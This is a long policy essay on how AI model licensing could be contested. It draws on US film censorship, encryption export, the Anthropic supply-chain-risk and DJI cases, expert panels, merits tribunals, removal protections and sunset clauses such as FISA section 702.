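In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. If the board rejected a film, the exhibitor had to sue and persuade a judge that the law protected it, and could not show the film in the meantime. In an earlier Maryland case, the first ruling took four months and the final one six.

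In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction and set three safeguards for censorship of this kind. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Until the court rules, the censor may hold the film back only for a brief, fixed period. The court must decide promptly. The justices pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books, under which a trial began within a day and the judge ruled within two days of its end.

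Under Maryland's law, a censor could block a film by doing nothing, because the exhibitor might give up. *Freedman* requires the censor to either license the film or go to court. A similar rule for AI licensing would matter to the laboratory with six employees, since it could get a judge's decision without first paying for a lawsuit.

The Court later narrowed the safeguards. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), on licences for sexually oriented businesses, the lead opinion kept the deadline and the prompt review but let the city wait for applicants to sue. It reasoned that Dallas was checking applicants' general qualifications rather than censoring particular works, and that someone whose whole business is at stake has a strong reason to go to court. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the case about park permits, the Court held that *Freedman* doesn't apply to content-neutral rules, which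 need only adequate standards and effective court review. Two years later it decided that ordinary court procedures are usually fast enough for licences with reasonably objective criteria.

Requiring a license above a computing threshold looks like requiring a park permit, while refusing a model because of what it might tell people looks more like film censorship. The 1990 argument that applicants have enough motive to sue is unconvincing for AI. Anthropic had its two best models at stake in June, but it negotiated, and a customer sued instead. Like the broadcaster Nexstar, a developer will need the same officials' approval again, so it has a good reason to stay out of court.

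### Encryption code as a munition

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department classified the program as a munition, so he needed an export licence to post the source code online, where foreigners could read it. He sued in 1995. A district judge ruled for him, and did so again after President Clinton moved encryption controls to the Commerce Department.

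In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed with her by two votes to one. It treated source code as a way for programmers to exchange ideas and found that the licensing system lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

That September the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, Commerce relaxed its rules to let people publish most encryption source code after notifying the government. The court sent the case back, and a renewed challenge ended in 2003 because the judge saw no concrete threat to Bernstein. He could now publish in practice, but the ruling in his favor was no longer binding. In republican terms, his freedom to publish depended on the officials' decision to relax the rules.

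### Claims against an export control

Most people who challenge a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary, unsupported by evidence or beyond the agency's powers. The Export Control Reform Act, in section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code, exempts export controls from that law's rulemaking requirements and its provisions on court review. The exemption covers licences for both chips and AI models. If Commerce refused the small laboratory an export licence for an arbitrary reason, the laboratory could not get the refusal overturned on that ground.

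An applicant can still bring two kinds of claim. One is that the refusal violated the Constitution, for example by punishing the applicant for criticising the government. The other is that officials acted entirely outside their powers, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* claim. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that this second claim rarely succeeds, and that the agency must have done something a statute specifically prohibits. Misreading a vague statute probably isn't enough. A company can also raise some defences if the government prosecutes or fines it, but it would first have to disobey the order.

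Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its software on Fable 5, tested these limits when it sued over the June order in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction.

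Legion also argued that the models fall under a legal protection for "informational materials". But Harvard Law Review explains that this protection belongs to a law on emergency sanctions, and export-control law has no equivalent. Legion's better argument was that using a model over the internet isn't an export. Even that argument might fail, because a judge could think Commerce had read the statute too broadly and still find no specific prohibition.

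Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and there is no public report of a ruling. The government could argue that the case is moot, meaning a court has nothing left to remedy. Legion could answer that Commerce kept the power to bring the controls back, and that American courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly to litigate. In August the appeals court in Washington refused to treat another national-security case as moot merely because officials had replaced the challenged decision with a newer one. But Legion would have to show a reasonable prospect of losing access again.

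Other people affected by the order had even less chance in court. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution, so a hospital in Ottawa could not have brought the constitutional claims. People who fear a model that officials have approved would also struggle to sue, because American courts require a plaintiff to show an injury that has happened or is about to happen. An applicant who was refused a licence can usually show one, but a patient worried about a future attack on the hospital can show only a risk. If only applicants can sue, officials who want to avoid lawsuits have a reason to approve models.

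### One dispute before two courts

Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon shows how much depends on the statute and the record. The case concerns government purchasing, where courts may give officials more freedom than they would over a licence to sell to the public. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a ban on the company's products, and in early March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, which it did on 9 March.

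The judge in California suspended the first designation on 26 March and ruled against it on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the evidence as slim. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the fear that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude once it was running on military systems, but the government later conceded that Anthropic had no such access. The government's remaining reason was distrust, based largely on what the company had told the press.

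The judge also considered what officials had done. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential. After the ban, the department kept negotiating a contract with it. The judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process beforehand and violated the statute, even though she applied the usual deferential standard to the department's reasoning. A deferential standard can still constrain officials if they have to give their reasons and act consistently with them.

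The appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the second designation. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with the military during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

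The second statute covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. By contrast, the statute in the California case referred to an adversary who might "subvert" a system, which implies hostility. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority's reading could also cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions that officials dislike. Judges can hold officials to an AI licensing statute, but loose wording may leave them little to enforce.

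The courts also disagreed about motive. The majority in Washington thought the ban came from the failed contract negotiations, since the department had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years. The California judge's account seems better supported, at least for the designation she reviewed, because the department cited Anthropic's hostility in the press in its own memorandum as a reason for raising the company's risk level. Still, the courts reached different conclusions from much the same events, so a developer can't count on a court to detect retaliation.

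Winning in California also helped Anthropic less than it might have because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, the government needed to win only once. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

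### Secret evidence

In its brief to the Washington court, Anthropic (2026) said that it did not receive the formal determination against it, dated 3 March, until 19 March. By then it had already sued and asked for emergency relief, so it had to challenge the decision before reading the reasons for it. Other companies never see all the reasons for decisions against them.

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, has been challenging its inclusion on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon gave DJI a report explaining the decision, but blacked out the entire explanation for one of the two findings it needed to list the company, that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. Congress has allowed the government to show classified evidence in these cases to the judge alone.

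The appeals court ruled in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* on 14 August 2026. Judge Garcia (2026) wrote that judges must uphold findings a reasonable person could accept, even if they would have decided differently. One finding was that DJI receives Chinese government assistance. The evidence included a news article saying that companies with a certain official status enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI said it had never received any through that status, but the court allowed the department to infer that it had. The court sided with DJI on the other finding, which was blacked out. It held that the lower court had been wrong to think the public evidence supported that finding, and sent the case back.

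DJI also complained that it had received no warning, but it lost on this point because it had argued only that the listing largely shut it out of its business, which is hard for a market leader to show. According to the blog Notice & Comment, the court held in a case about the same list that before the department decides, it must show the company Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond. This right is valuable, but it doesn't cover classified evidence.

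AI licensing would probably produce a lot of classified evidence, such as intelligence about foreign hackers. Letting a judge see it is much better than showing it to nobody, but a judge may not know what to ask. In June, for instance, testing whether weaker models could write the same exploit required people who knew the models. Britain gives some litigants a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues for them but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. In AI cases, the advocate would need a technical expert with the same clearance.

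### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that models stay at the top of its capability index for a median of about seven weeks. The table compares that period with the June order and with recent cases, assuming that officials block a model that would have led for exactly 49 days and that the developer sues at once.

| What happened | Days | Multiple of 49 days |
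|---|---|---|
| Commerce imposed and then lifted the June controls | 18 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic sued in California and won a temporary injunction | 17 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic sued in Washington and the court refused to suspend the designation | 30 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic sued in California and won a final judgment | 171 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic sued in Washington and lost | 200 | 4.1 |
| DJI sued and won a partial victory on appeal | about 670 | about 14 |

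The Washington proceedings took 200 days even on an expedited schedule. A developer that waited that long for its licence would typically see about four models hold the top place in turn. Only the injunction came quickly enough to save most of the 49 days, and the developer would still have lost a third of them. DJI had a related problem, because the department published a new list while the company was challenging the old one, and another before the appeals court ruled.

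The comparison has limits, because a model can earn money long after a rival has overtaken it, and most small developers never lead any index. But delay still hurts these developers, since customers may have moved to other models by the time the court rules. The government loses little from delay, which gives officials a strong position in any negotiation.

### Getting a ruling in time

Lawmakers could let officials block a model immediately, but only for a short time, to deal with emergencies that can't wait for a hearing. Similarly, a restraining order that an American judge issues without hearing the other side expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. Under a 14-day limit, the June order would have lapsed on 26 June. The law would also have to bar a second order on the same facts, so that officials couldn't prolong the block by issuing one short order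 after another.

The law could also require the government to apply to a judge, as *Freedman* did for film censors. At least one draft AI bill takes this approach. The official would have to give written reasons and defend them while the model was still new, and a developer afraid to sue would still get a hearing. But the judge might approve the government's applications with little scrutiny. Between 1979 and 2012, the US court that approves secret surveillance heard only from the government and rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. Its judges did make officials change some applications before approving them, so the figure exaggerates how compliant they were. Still, an AI court would do better to hear from the developer and from users like Legion.

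A third possibility is to let officials act freely and pay damages if a court later finds against them. This would need new legislation, since the 1946 act doesn't provide for damages and the federal government is generally immune from claims over its officials' policy judgments. In Ingham and Lovett's model, damages would raise the burden of interfering. But the Treasury would pay, so the official might hardly notice. Damages would also protect applicants in proportion to their revenue. An office that faced a bill of $200 million for wrongly blocking a large company, and $50,000 for wrongly blocking the six employees, would take more care with the large company, although the six employees need protection more.

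The first two options work well together. An official could block a model for two weeks, and the block would end unless the government had persuaded a judge by then. Damages would also help people who lost money in those two weeks, but they come too late to control the decision. Two weeks is very little time to judge a difficult technical question, though, and a judge who isn't sure may side with the government.

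### Whether agencies change

Winning in court doesn't guarantee a licence. A judge who finds a refusal unlawful usually sends the application back to the same agency, which can refuse again for better reasons. In *To the Chevron Station* (1990), the law professors Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of the cases they studied that American appeals courts had sent back to federal agencies. In Australia, Robin Creyke and John McMillan surveyed federal agencies and reported in 2004 that about 60% of people who won judicial review cases eventually got a favourable decision. Neither study measured how often agencies behaved better because they feared a lawsuit, the effect republicans care about most.

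Research on English local councils comes closer to that question, with mixed results. Lucinda Platt, Maurice Sunkin and Kerman Calvo (2010) found that more court challenges against councils tended to be followed by better official performance ratings. Simon Halliday (2004) studied how three councils handled applications from homeless people. All three had often been sued, but their staff still regularly made unlawful decisions, partly because they didn't know the law well, worked with tight budgets and were suspicious of applicants. An AI licensing office should find compliance easier because it would handle far fewer cases and its lawyers could read every refusal.

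Court review can also backfire by discouraging an agency from making rules. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe how the US car safety agency lost several court cases over its rules in the 1970s, then made fewer rules and relied more on recalling defective cars, which judges rarely disturbed. Later statistical work by Jason and Susan Yackee found little evidence of a comparable slowdown across federal rulemaking, so the car agency may be unusual. But export-control officials already have an easy alternative to making rules, the "is informed" letter. If judges examined an AI agency's published criteria closely and its letters hardly at all, the agency would have an incentive to publish less and write more letters.

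## Hearings, appeals and independent bodies

Judges check whether a refusal was lawful, but few would think it their job to decide whether the six-person laboratory is right that cheaper tests would find the same dangers. Courts also mostly hear from people who can afford lawyers. A rural clinic that loses its translation model is unlikely to spend several hundred thousand dollars on a federal lawsuit.

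Other licensing systems use hearings, expert panels and appeal tribunals to handle technical disputes. These differ a good deal in who may speak and what they can change.

### A hearing before the licence

An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a reactor. Under the Atomic Energy Act, people whose interests the licence may affect can request a hearing, and the NRC "shall admit any such person as a party" (quoted in Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue*, 2025).

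A neighbour who wants a hearing must first show such an interest, which the NRC generally presumes for people living within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor. The neighbour must also submit a "contention", a specific objection to the application supported by facts or expert opinion. A general fear of radiation would fail, but a claim that the company's flood calculations ignore a recent storm might succeed. If a licensing board, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, accepts the contention, it hears evidence from the company, the neighbour and the NRC's staff. The board can refuse the licence or add conditions. The loser can appeal to the commissioners and then to a court.

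Outright refusals are rare. In January 1984 a board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron nuclear plant in Illinois because of poor quality control, then allowed it that October after hearing more evidence. In 2012 another board refused a licence for a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because a French company owned the applicant. Hearings probably achieve more than the number of refusals suggests, since companies may fix problems in advance when they expect a neighbour to find them.

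The more serious weakness is that the NRC decides who can join its licensing proceedings. In the 2025 *Texas* case, opponents of a nuclear waste store tried to challenge its licence in court. The NRC had refused to let some of them join the proceeding, while others had only sent in comments. The Supreme Court held that none of them could sue, because only a party to the proceeding can challenge the resulting licence. An AI office with the same power could prevent court challenges to its approvals by refusing to admit objectors as parties.

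Hearings have also been slow. The NRC says they have run well past the 12 to 18 months in which a presidential order now requires it to finish licensing. A new rule for proceedings that open from 3 December 2026, described in National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), is meant to finish most contested cases in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six, partly by starting hearings while staff are still reviewing the application. The NRC kept its test for who may take part and dropped a plan to limit representation by people who aren't lawyers, which would matter to a clinic. But objectors must now name the legal requirement they think the application breaks, and the staff no longer have to provide a hearing file.

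### A panel of outside experts

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a panel of outside experts about a new drug before deciding whether to approve it. The company and the FDA's reviewers present their evidence, and members of the public can speak during a set part of the meeting. The panel then questions both sides and votes in public. Most members are scientists or doctors, though panels also include consumer representatives. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote, but the transcript is public, so people can see what advice an official ignored.

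*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021 and found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of votes. The FDA granted 142 of the 147 first approvals that committees supported and 20 of the 60 they opposed. Some of the companies in those 20 cases may have produced better evidence after the vote, but *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, notes that the FDA mostly didn't reconvene its advisers before approving drugs they had voted against. A company could therefore be more confident that the FDA would follow a favourable vote than patients who feared the drug could be that it would follow an unfavourable one.

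The FDA also decides when to consult its panels. For many new drugs, it must either consult one or explain in writing why it didn't. Public Citizen, a campaign group, cites research showing that the FDA had consulted panels on 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 and 6% of those it approved in 2021. According to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, the FDA held seven panel meetings that year and went against the panel after three of them. It then held no meetings on individual drugs until April 2026. If an AI office could consult experts only when it expected them to agree, their review would provide little independent scrutiny, even though it would appear independent.

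Politicians can also influence a panel through its membership or its workload. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides (small protein-like molecules) despite little evidence that they were safe or effective. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) called the vote a victory for the health secretary's agenda. Before the meeting, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* had reported that staff were worried about conflicts of interest. None of this proves that anyone steered the vote, but the public could trust it more easily if the FDA didn't choose the panel's members. The NRC is narrowing the work of its expert committee on reactor safety under a presidential order. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days.

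### Deciding again on the merits

A merits tribunal can replace an official's decision with its own. Australia has a general merits tribunal, which reviews many kinds of federal decision and can include members with relevant expertise. It looks at the evidence again, including evidence the official never saw, and works out what the best decision would be. It can then confirm the original decision, change it, replace it or send it back.

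In 2005 Australia's environment minister allowed two zoos to import eight elephants from Thailand. Animal welfare groups appealed to the tribunal, which heard from experts on how elephants live in captivity. In February 2006, about seven months after the minister's decision, the tribunal allowed the import but imposed stricter conditions. A court reviewing only the legality of the decision could not have decided what conditions the elephants needed, such as the type of floor.

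Success rates on appeal vary widely by subject. In England, where a planning inspector can reconsider a refusal of permission to build, developers have recently won roughly three appeals in ten. In British disability benefit cases, where a doctor has usually sat alongside a judge, claimants have recently won about two-thirds of the appeals that reached a hearing. These figures show that officials who have followed the correct procedure often reach conclusions that a second expert rejects. They don't measure the share of all original decisions that were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

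The laboratory could use such a tribunal to argue that its cheaper tests are good enough. If the tribunal agreed, it could grant the licence, perhaps on condition that the laboratory run one extra test. Its power to do so would depend on whether the four-million-dollar requirement came from policy or statute. Australia's tribunal can depart from a minister's policy for good reason, but not from a statute. If the legislature had written the full set of tests into the law, the tribunal would have to apply them, and the laboratory would again have to seek votes. Legislators who want appeals to work should therefore set the aim in the statute and leave the choice of test to guidelines.

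### Contesting an approval

Under English planning law, a developer who is refused permission can appeal on the merits, but neighbours who oppose an approval can only ask a court whether it was lawful. Ireland has long let both appeal on the merits. An Irish neighbour who comments on an application, traditionally for a fee of €20, can appeal against an approval to a national planning body, which considers the application afresh.

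An approval can leave patients exposed to a careless company's power, which licensing is supposed to let them check. If only developers can appeal, a patient whose hospital is vulnerable to attack has no way to object. A developer of AI models might still prefer the English arrangement, on the ground that a refusal takes an option away from the developer and an approval takes nothing from anyone, but this leaves out the patient's exposure to that power.

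Patients and developers need an equal chance to be heard, though they can't use the same procedure. A refused developer is easy to identify, but a model that is good at hacking puts almost everyone at some risk, and there is no equivalent of living within 50 miles of a reactor. Giving everyone a hearing would overwhelm the office, while requiring objectors to show a special personal risk might exclude everyone. Lawmakers could let hospital associations, unions and similar groups object, and fund a public advocate to investigate objections from people no group represents. The advocate would need to see the test results, including secret ones. Objectors would have to name a specific danger and give some evidence for it, much as the NRC requires.

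The main drawback of this right is delay. A leading AI model typically stays ahead for seven weeks, while the NRC's quickest hearings take just under six months and its longer ones about a year. A year's delay matters less to the owner of a reactor, which can run for sixty years. Rivals could also pay people to object, and in Ireland developers have complained of objectors who demand money to drop an appeal. An AI law could require objectors to disclose their funders and make it an offence to ask for payment to withdraw.

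Lawmakers could reduce the delay by running the hearing and the tests at the same time. Suppose officials need 60 days to test a model and then hold a 45-day hearing, for a total of 105 days. If people can file objections from the day the developer applies, and officials share results as they arrive, the hearing might add only the 10 or 15 days needed to argue about the last results.

The timing of a hearing should also depend on whether anyone can undo the release. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, it can switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June. The office could let such a model go on sale while objectors make their case, and withdraw it if they win. Nobody can recall published weights, so objectors to their release need a hearing first. That wait would be harder on the six employees if they planned to publish a small model, which is a reason to exempt weak models from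 licensing.

### Citizens as editors

Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, argues that moving decisions from politicians to these bodies can make a country more democratic. He thinks democracy should ensure that government follows the considerations people accept as relevant when they argue in public, such as general prosperity or a complaint that a policy would hurt rural areas. Politicians can be bad at this even when they win elections fairly. If democracy existed instead to carry out the people's collective will, giving power to unelected boards would take something away from the people.

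Ministers have an interest of their own in licensing decisions. One facing an election might approve a model because its developer employs thousands of people in a marginal constituency. Public anger can also sway them. Pettit discusses the 1988 American presidential election, in which Michael Dukakis suffered badly over a crime that a prisoner committed while on temporary release under a Massachusetts programme, though the state's crime figures compared well with those of other states. After a frightening AI accident, a minister could win votes by blocking every model. Pettit would give such decisions to bodies like electoral commissions, which work under guidelines that all parties have accepted, while parliament keeps ultimate control at arm's length.

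Pettit compares citizens to newspaper editors. Politicians write the laws, but elections alone can't stop them from serving only a majority or a few insiders, so citizens need to be able to reject or amend what politicians write. An editor controls an article by changing it, by having the power to change it, and by making the writer careful. Courts, tribunals and ombudsmen give citizens these kinds of control, and Pettit thinks they must be separate from the politicians whose decisions they examine. On this account, nuclear licensing hearings that rarely end in refusal may still give neighbours considerable control.

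The obvious objection to independent bodies is that nobody reviews their decisions. Yang argues that insulating agencies from politics in this way undermines non-domination. The public can't, for example, vote out a tribunal that always believes the three largest companies. Pettit also argues that a body can be under popular control because of the way people set it up. *democracy setup and control* (2007), a philosophy blog post, describes this argument in connection with assemblies chosen by lot. But setup alone seems insufficient, since even a carefully chosen body could come to dominate the people who chose it, as Ulysses's crew could have dominated him.

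In the 2004 paper, Pettit asks that independent bodies stay accountable after they are set up. Parliament keeps ultimate control over an electoral commission, for example, and the commission must justify its decisions and would face a public outcry if it couldn't. These checks are reasonable for electoral boundaries, which every party watches closely. Fewer people would watch AI test results, so a licensing tribunal would need stronger arrangements, such as published reasons, fixed terms for its members and a legislature that can rewrite its guidelines but can't interfere in a pending case.

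### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Pettit assumes that a politician can't dismiss the members of an independent body for making an unwelcome decision. In the United States, the Supreme Court has largely removed that protection. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the dismissal letters cited none of these grounds and called the commissioners' service "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities".

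On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held 6–3 that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court counted making binding rules and deciding cases within an agency as executive power. An American AI licensing commission would presumably do both. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". In dissent, Justice Sotomayor asked why agencies that influence monetary policy should be the only exception.

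Defenders of the ruling can fairly argue that it increases popular control over general policy, such as how strict the AI licensing criteria should be, because voters can remove a president but have no direct way to remove a commissioner. The argument is much weaker for individual licences, because a president is elected on hundreds of issues at once and few voters will notice how one company fares. If a licensing commission had existed in February, when Trump announced his ban on Anthropic's products, its members would have decided the company's next application knowing that he could dismiss them. The company would have had good reason to doubt that a refusal was just tough luck.

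Congress still has some options, such as requiring commissioners from both parties to agree before a commission acts. But a president might dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty, so that the commission couldn't act. The effect on licensing would depend on the default. If every model needs the commission's approval, none could be licensed, but if a license is granted automatically after 60 days without an answer, every application would succeed. Congress would have to choose the default knowing that a president could bring it about. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect specialist courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, so nobody can be sure that an American merits tribunal for AI would be independent.

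### Dentists and teeth whitening

Even a body that politicians cannot control may come under the influence of the industry it licenses, a problem called regulatory capture. American states license many occupations through boards, and a 2017 survey by the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth found that members of the licensed profession dominated about 85% of them.

Practising dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. When beauty salons and kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them and their suppliers to stop, and many did. The board could have asked a state court to decide whether whitening counted as dentistry, but it didn't. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a board controlled by members of the profession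 it regulates is subject to antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. The supervisor can't be a competitor, must review the substance of the board's decisions and must be able to veto them.

Research on licensing in general is less damning than this case, but it suggests that established practitioners benefit. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) found that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar unlicensed ones, though some of that gap might reflect better skills. In a 2000 study of dentistry, Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser licensing. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with healthier teeth.

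The 2015 ruling doesn't govern federal agencies, but its reasoning applies well to AI. The people who know most about testing models often work for the largest laboratories, so an office should hear their evidence about which tests work. But they shouldn't vote on which tests everyone must pass, because expensive tests would hurt their employers' smaller competitors most. Excluding them also has a drawback. In *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, McKenzie reports one consultant's view that the FDA's limits on panel members with industry ties may have reduced its access to specialists.

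Evaluators who test a model face a different pressure if its developer chooses and pays them, because they may not be hired again after a harsh report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

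An AI office could copy most of this by charging developers a levy, choosing the evaluator itself and paying a second one to repeat some of the tests. Checking would be harder than in Gujarat, because a pollution reading is easier to repeat than an attempt to make a model hack a network. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to the model, and a developer could punish a critical report by giving slower or narrower access next time. The law would have to specify that access in advance, or developers could still pressure evaluators even after they stopped paying them directly.

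## Expiry dates and legislative renewal

Courts and tribunals can correct individual licences, but only the legislature can decide whether the country still needs a licensing law. Once a law is in place, legislators can avoid that question for decades. A sunset clause makes it harder to avoid, because it ends a law, or a power within it, on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it.

### Who has to find the votes

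Suppose Congress passes an AI licensing law with no end date, and five years later most legislators have turned against it. To repeal it, they need a majority of the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators (since 41 can refuse to end debate) and the president's signature. A president who likes the power can veto the repeal, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If the law instead expires after five years, opponents can decline to renew it, and its supporters need the House, 60 senators and the president to keep it.

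Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, calls an expiry date a change of default rule and finds the argument for one in the first Congress, which debated whether a tax on imports should expire. Some members thought an expiry date was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison thought a permanent revenue law went against republican principles, and his proposal for an expiry date won.

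Modern republicans can make a similar case. Ulysses's crew were to untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens. If he had not told them when to untie him, he would have depended on their judgment, much as a legislature that grants a power indefinitely depends on officials. Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for only two years at a time because legislators would have to vote again "in the face of their constituents", and the opposition could use the vote to warn the public.

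None of this helps a particular applicant. If the agency wrongly refuses the six-person laboratory in the second month of a three-year term, the laboratory must wait 34 months for the law to expire, about 20 times as long as a leading model typically stays on top. The renewal vote is then on the whole law, and few legislators will have heard of the laboratory. Even if the law lapses, nobody will have ruled that the refusal was wrong. An expiry date gives the legislature some control over the agency, but the laboratory still needs a court or tribunal to review its case.

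### Surveillance powers

Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act by 357–66 in the House and 98–1 in the Senate. It scheduled about half of the Act's powers to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after short extensions, it made most of these permanent and set new expiry dates for a few, including section 215, which let the FBI demand business records.

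In May 2011 the Senate voted 72–23 to renew section 215 of the Patriot Act for four years. The National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which the public did not know until Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. At the next deadline, in 2015, the powers lapsed for a day before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection and extended the rest. The 2011 deadline had changed little, and the most obvious difference in 2015 was that the bulk collection was public knowledge.

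Section 215 and two related powers expired again on 15 March 2020. The Senate passed a 77-day extension a day late, according to FPRI's *The FBI's FISA Process Is Broken* (2020), but the two houses never agreed on a renewal that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* explains that grandfather clauses let officials keep using the powers in older investigations, and the Justice Department later confirmed that it had done so in a limited number of cases.

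Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and a group of legislators from both parties has long wanted to require a warrant to search for the Americans' messages. Congress created the power in 2008 with an expiry date. The Senate renewed it by 73–23 in 2012, 65–34 in 2018 and 60–34 in 2024. In 2024 a warrant requirement failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, and House leaders cut the new term from five years to two to win votes.

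The next deadline was therefore 20 April 2026. Republican rebels defeated renewals of five years and 18 months, and on 17 April Congress passed a ten-day extension (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026). On 29 April the House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal, but attached a ban on a government digital currency that doomed the bill in the Senate. Hours before the extension expired, Congress settled for another 45 days, which the House approved 261–111 (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026).

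On 5 June the Senate refused, 47–52, to take up the House's bill. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that six days later the House failed to pass another short extension as members left for a recess. Section 702 lapsed at the end of Friday 12 June, the day Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic.

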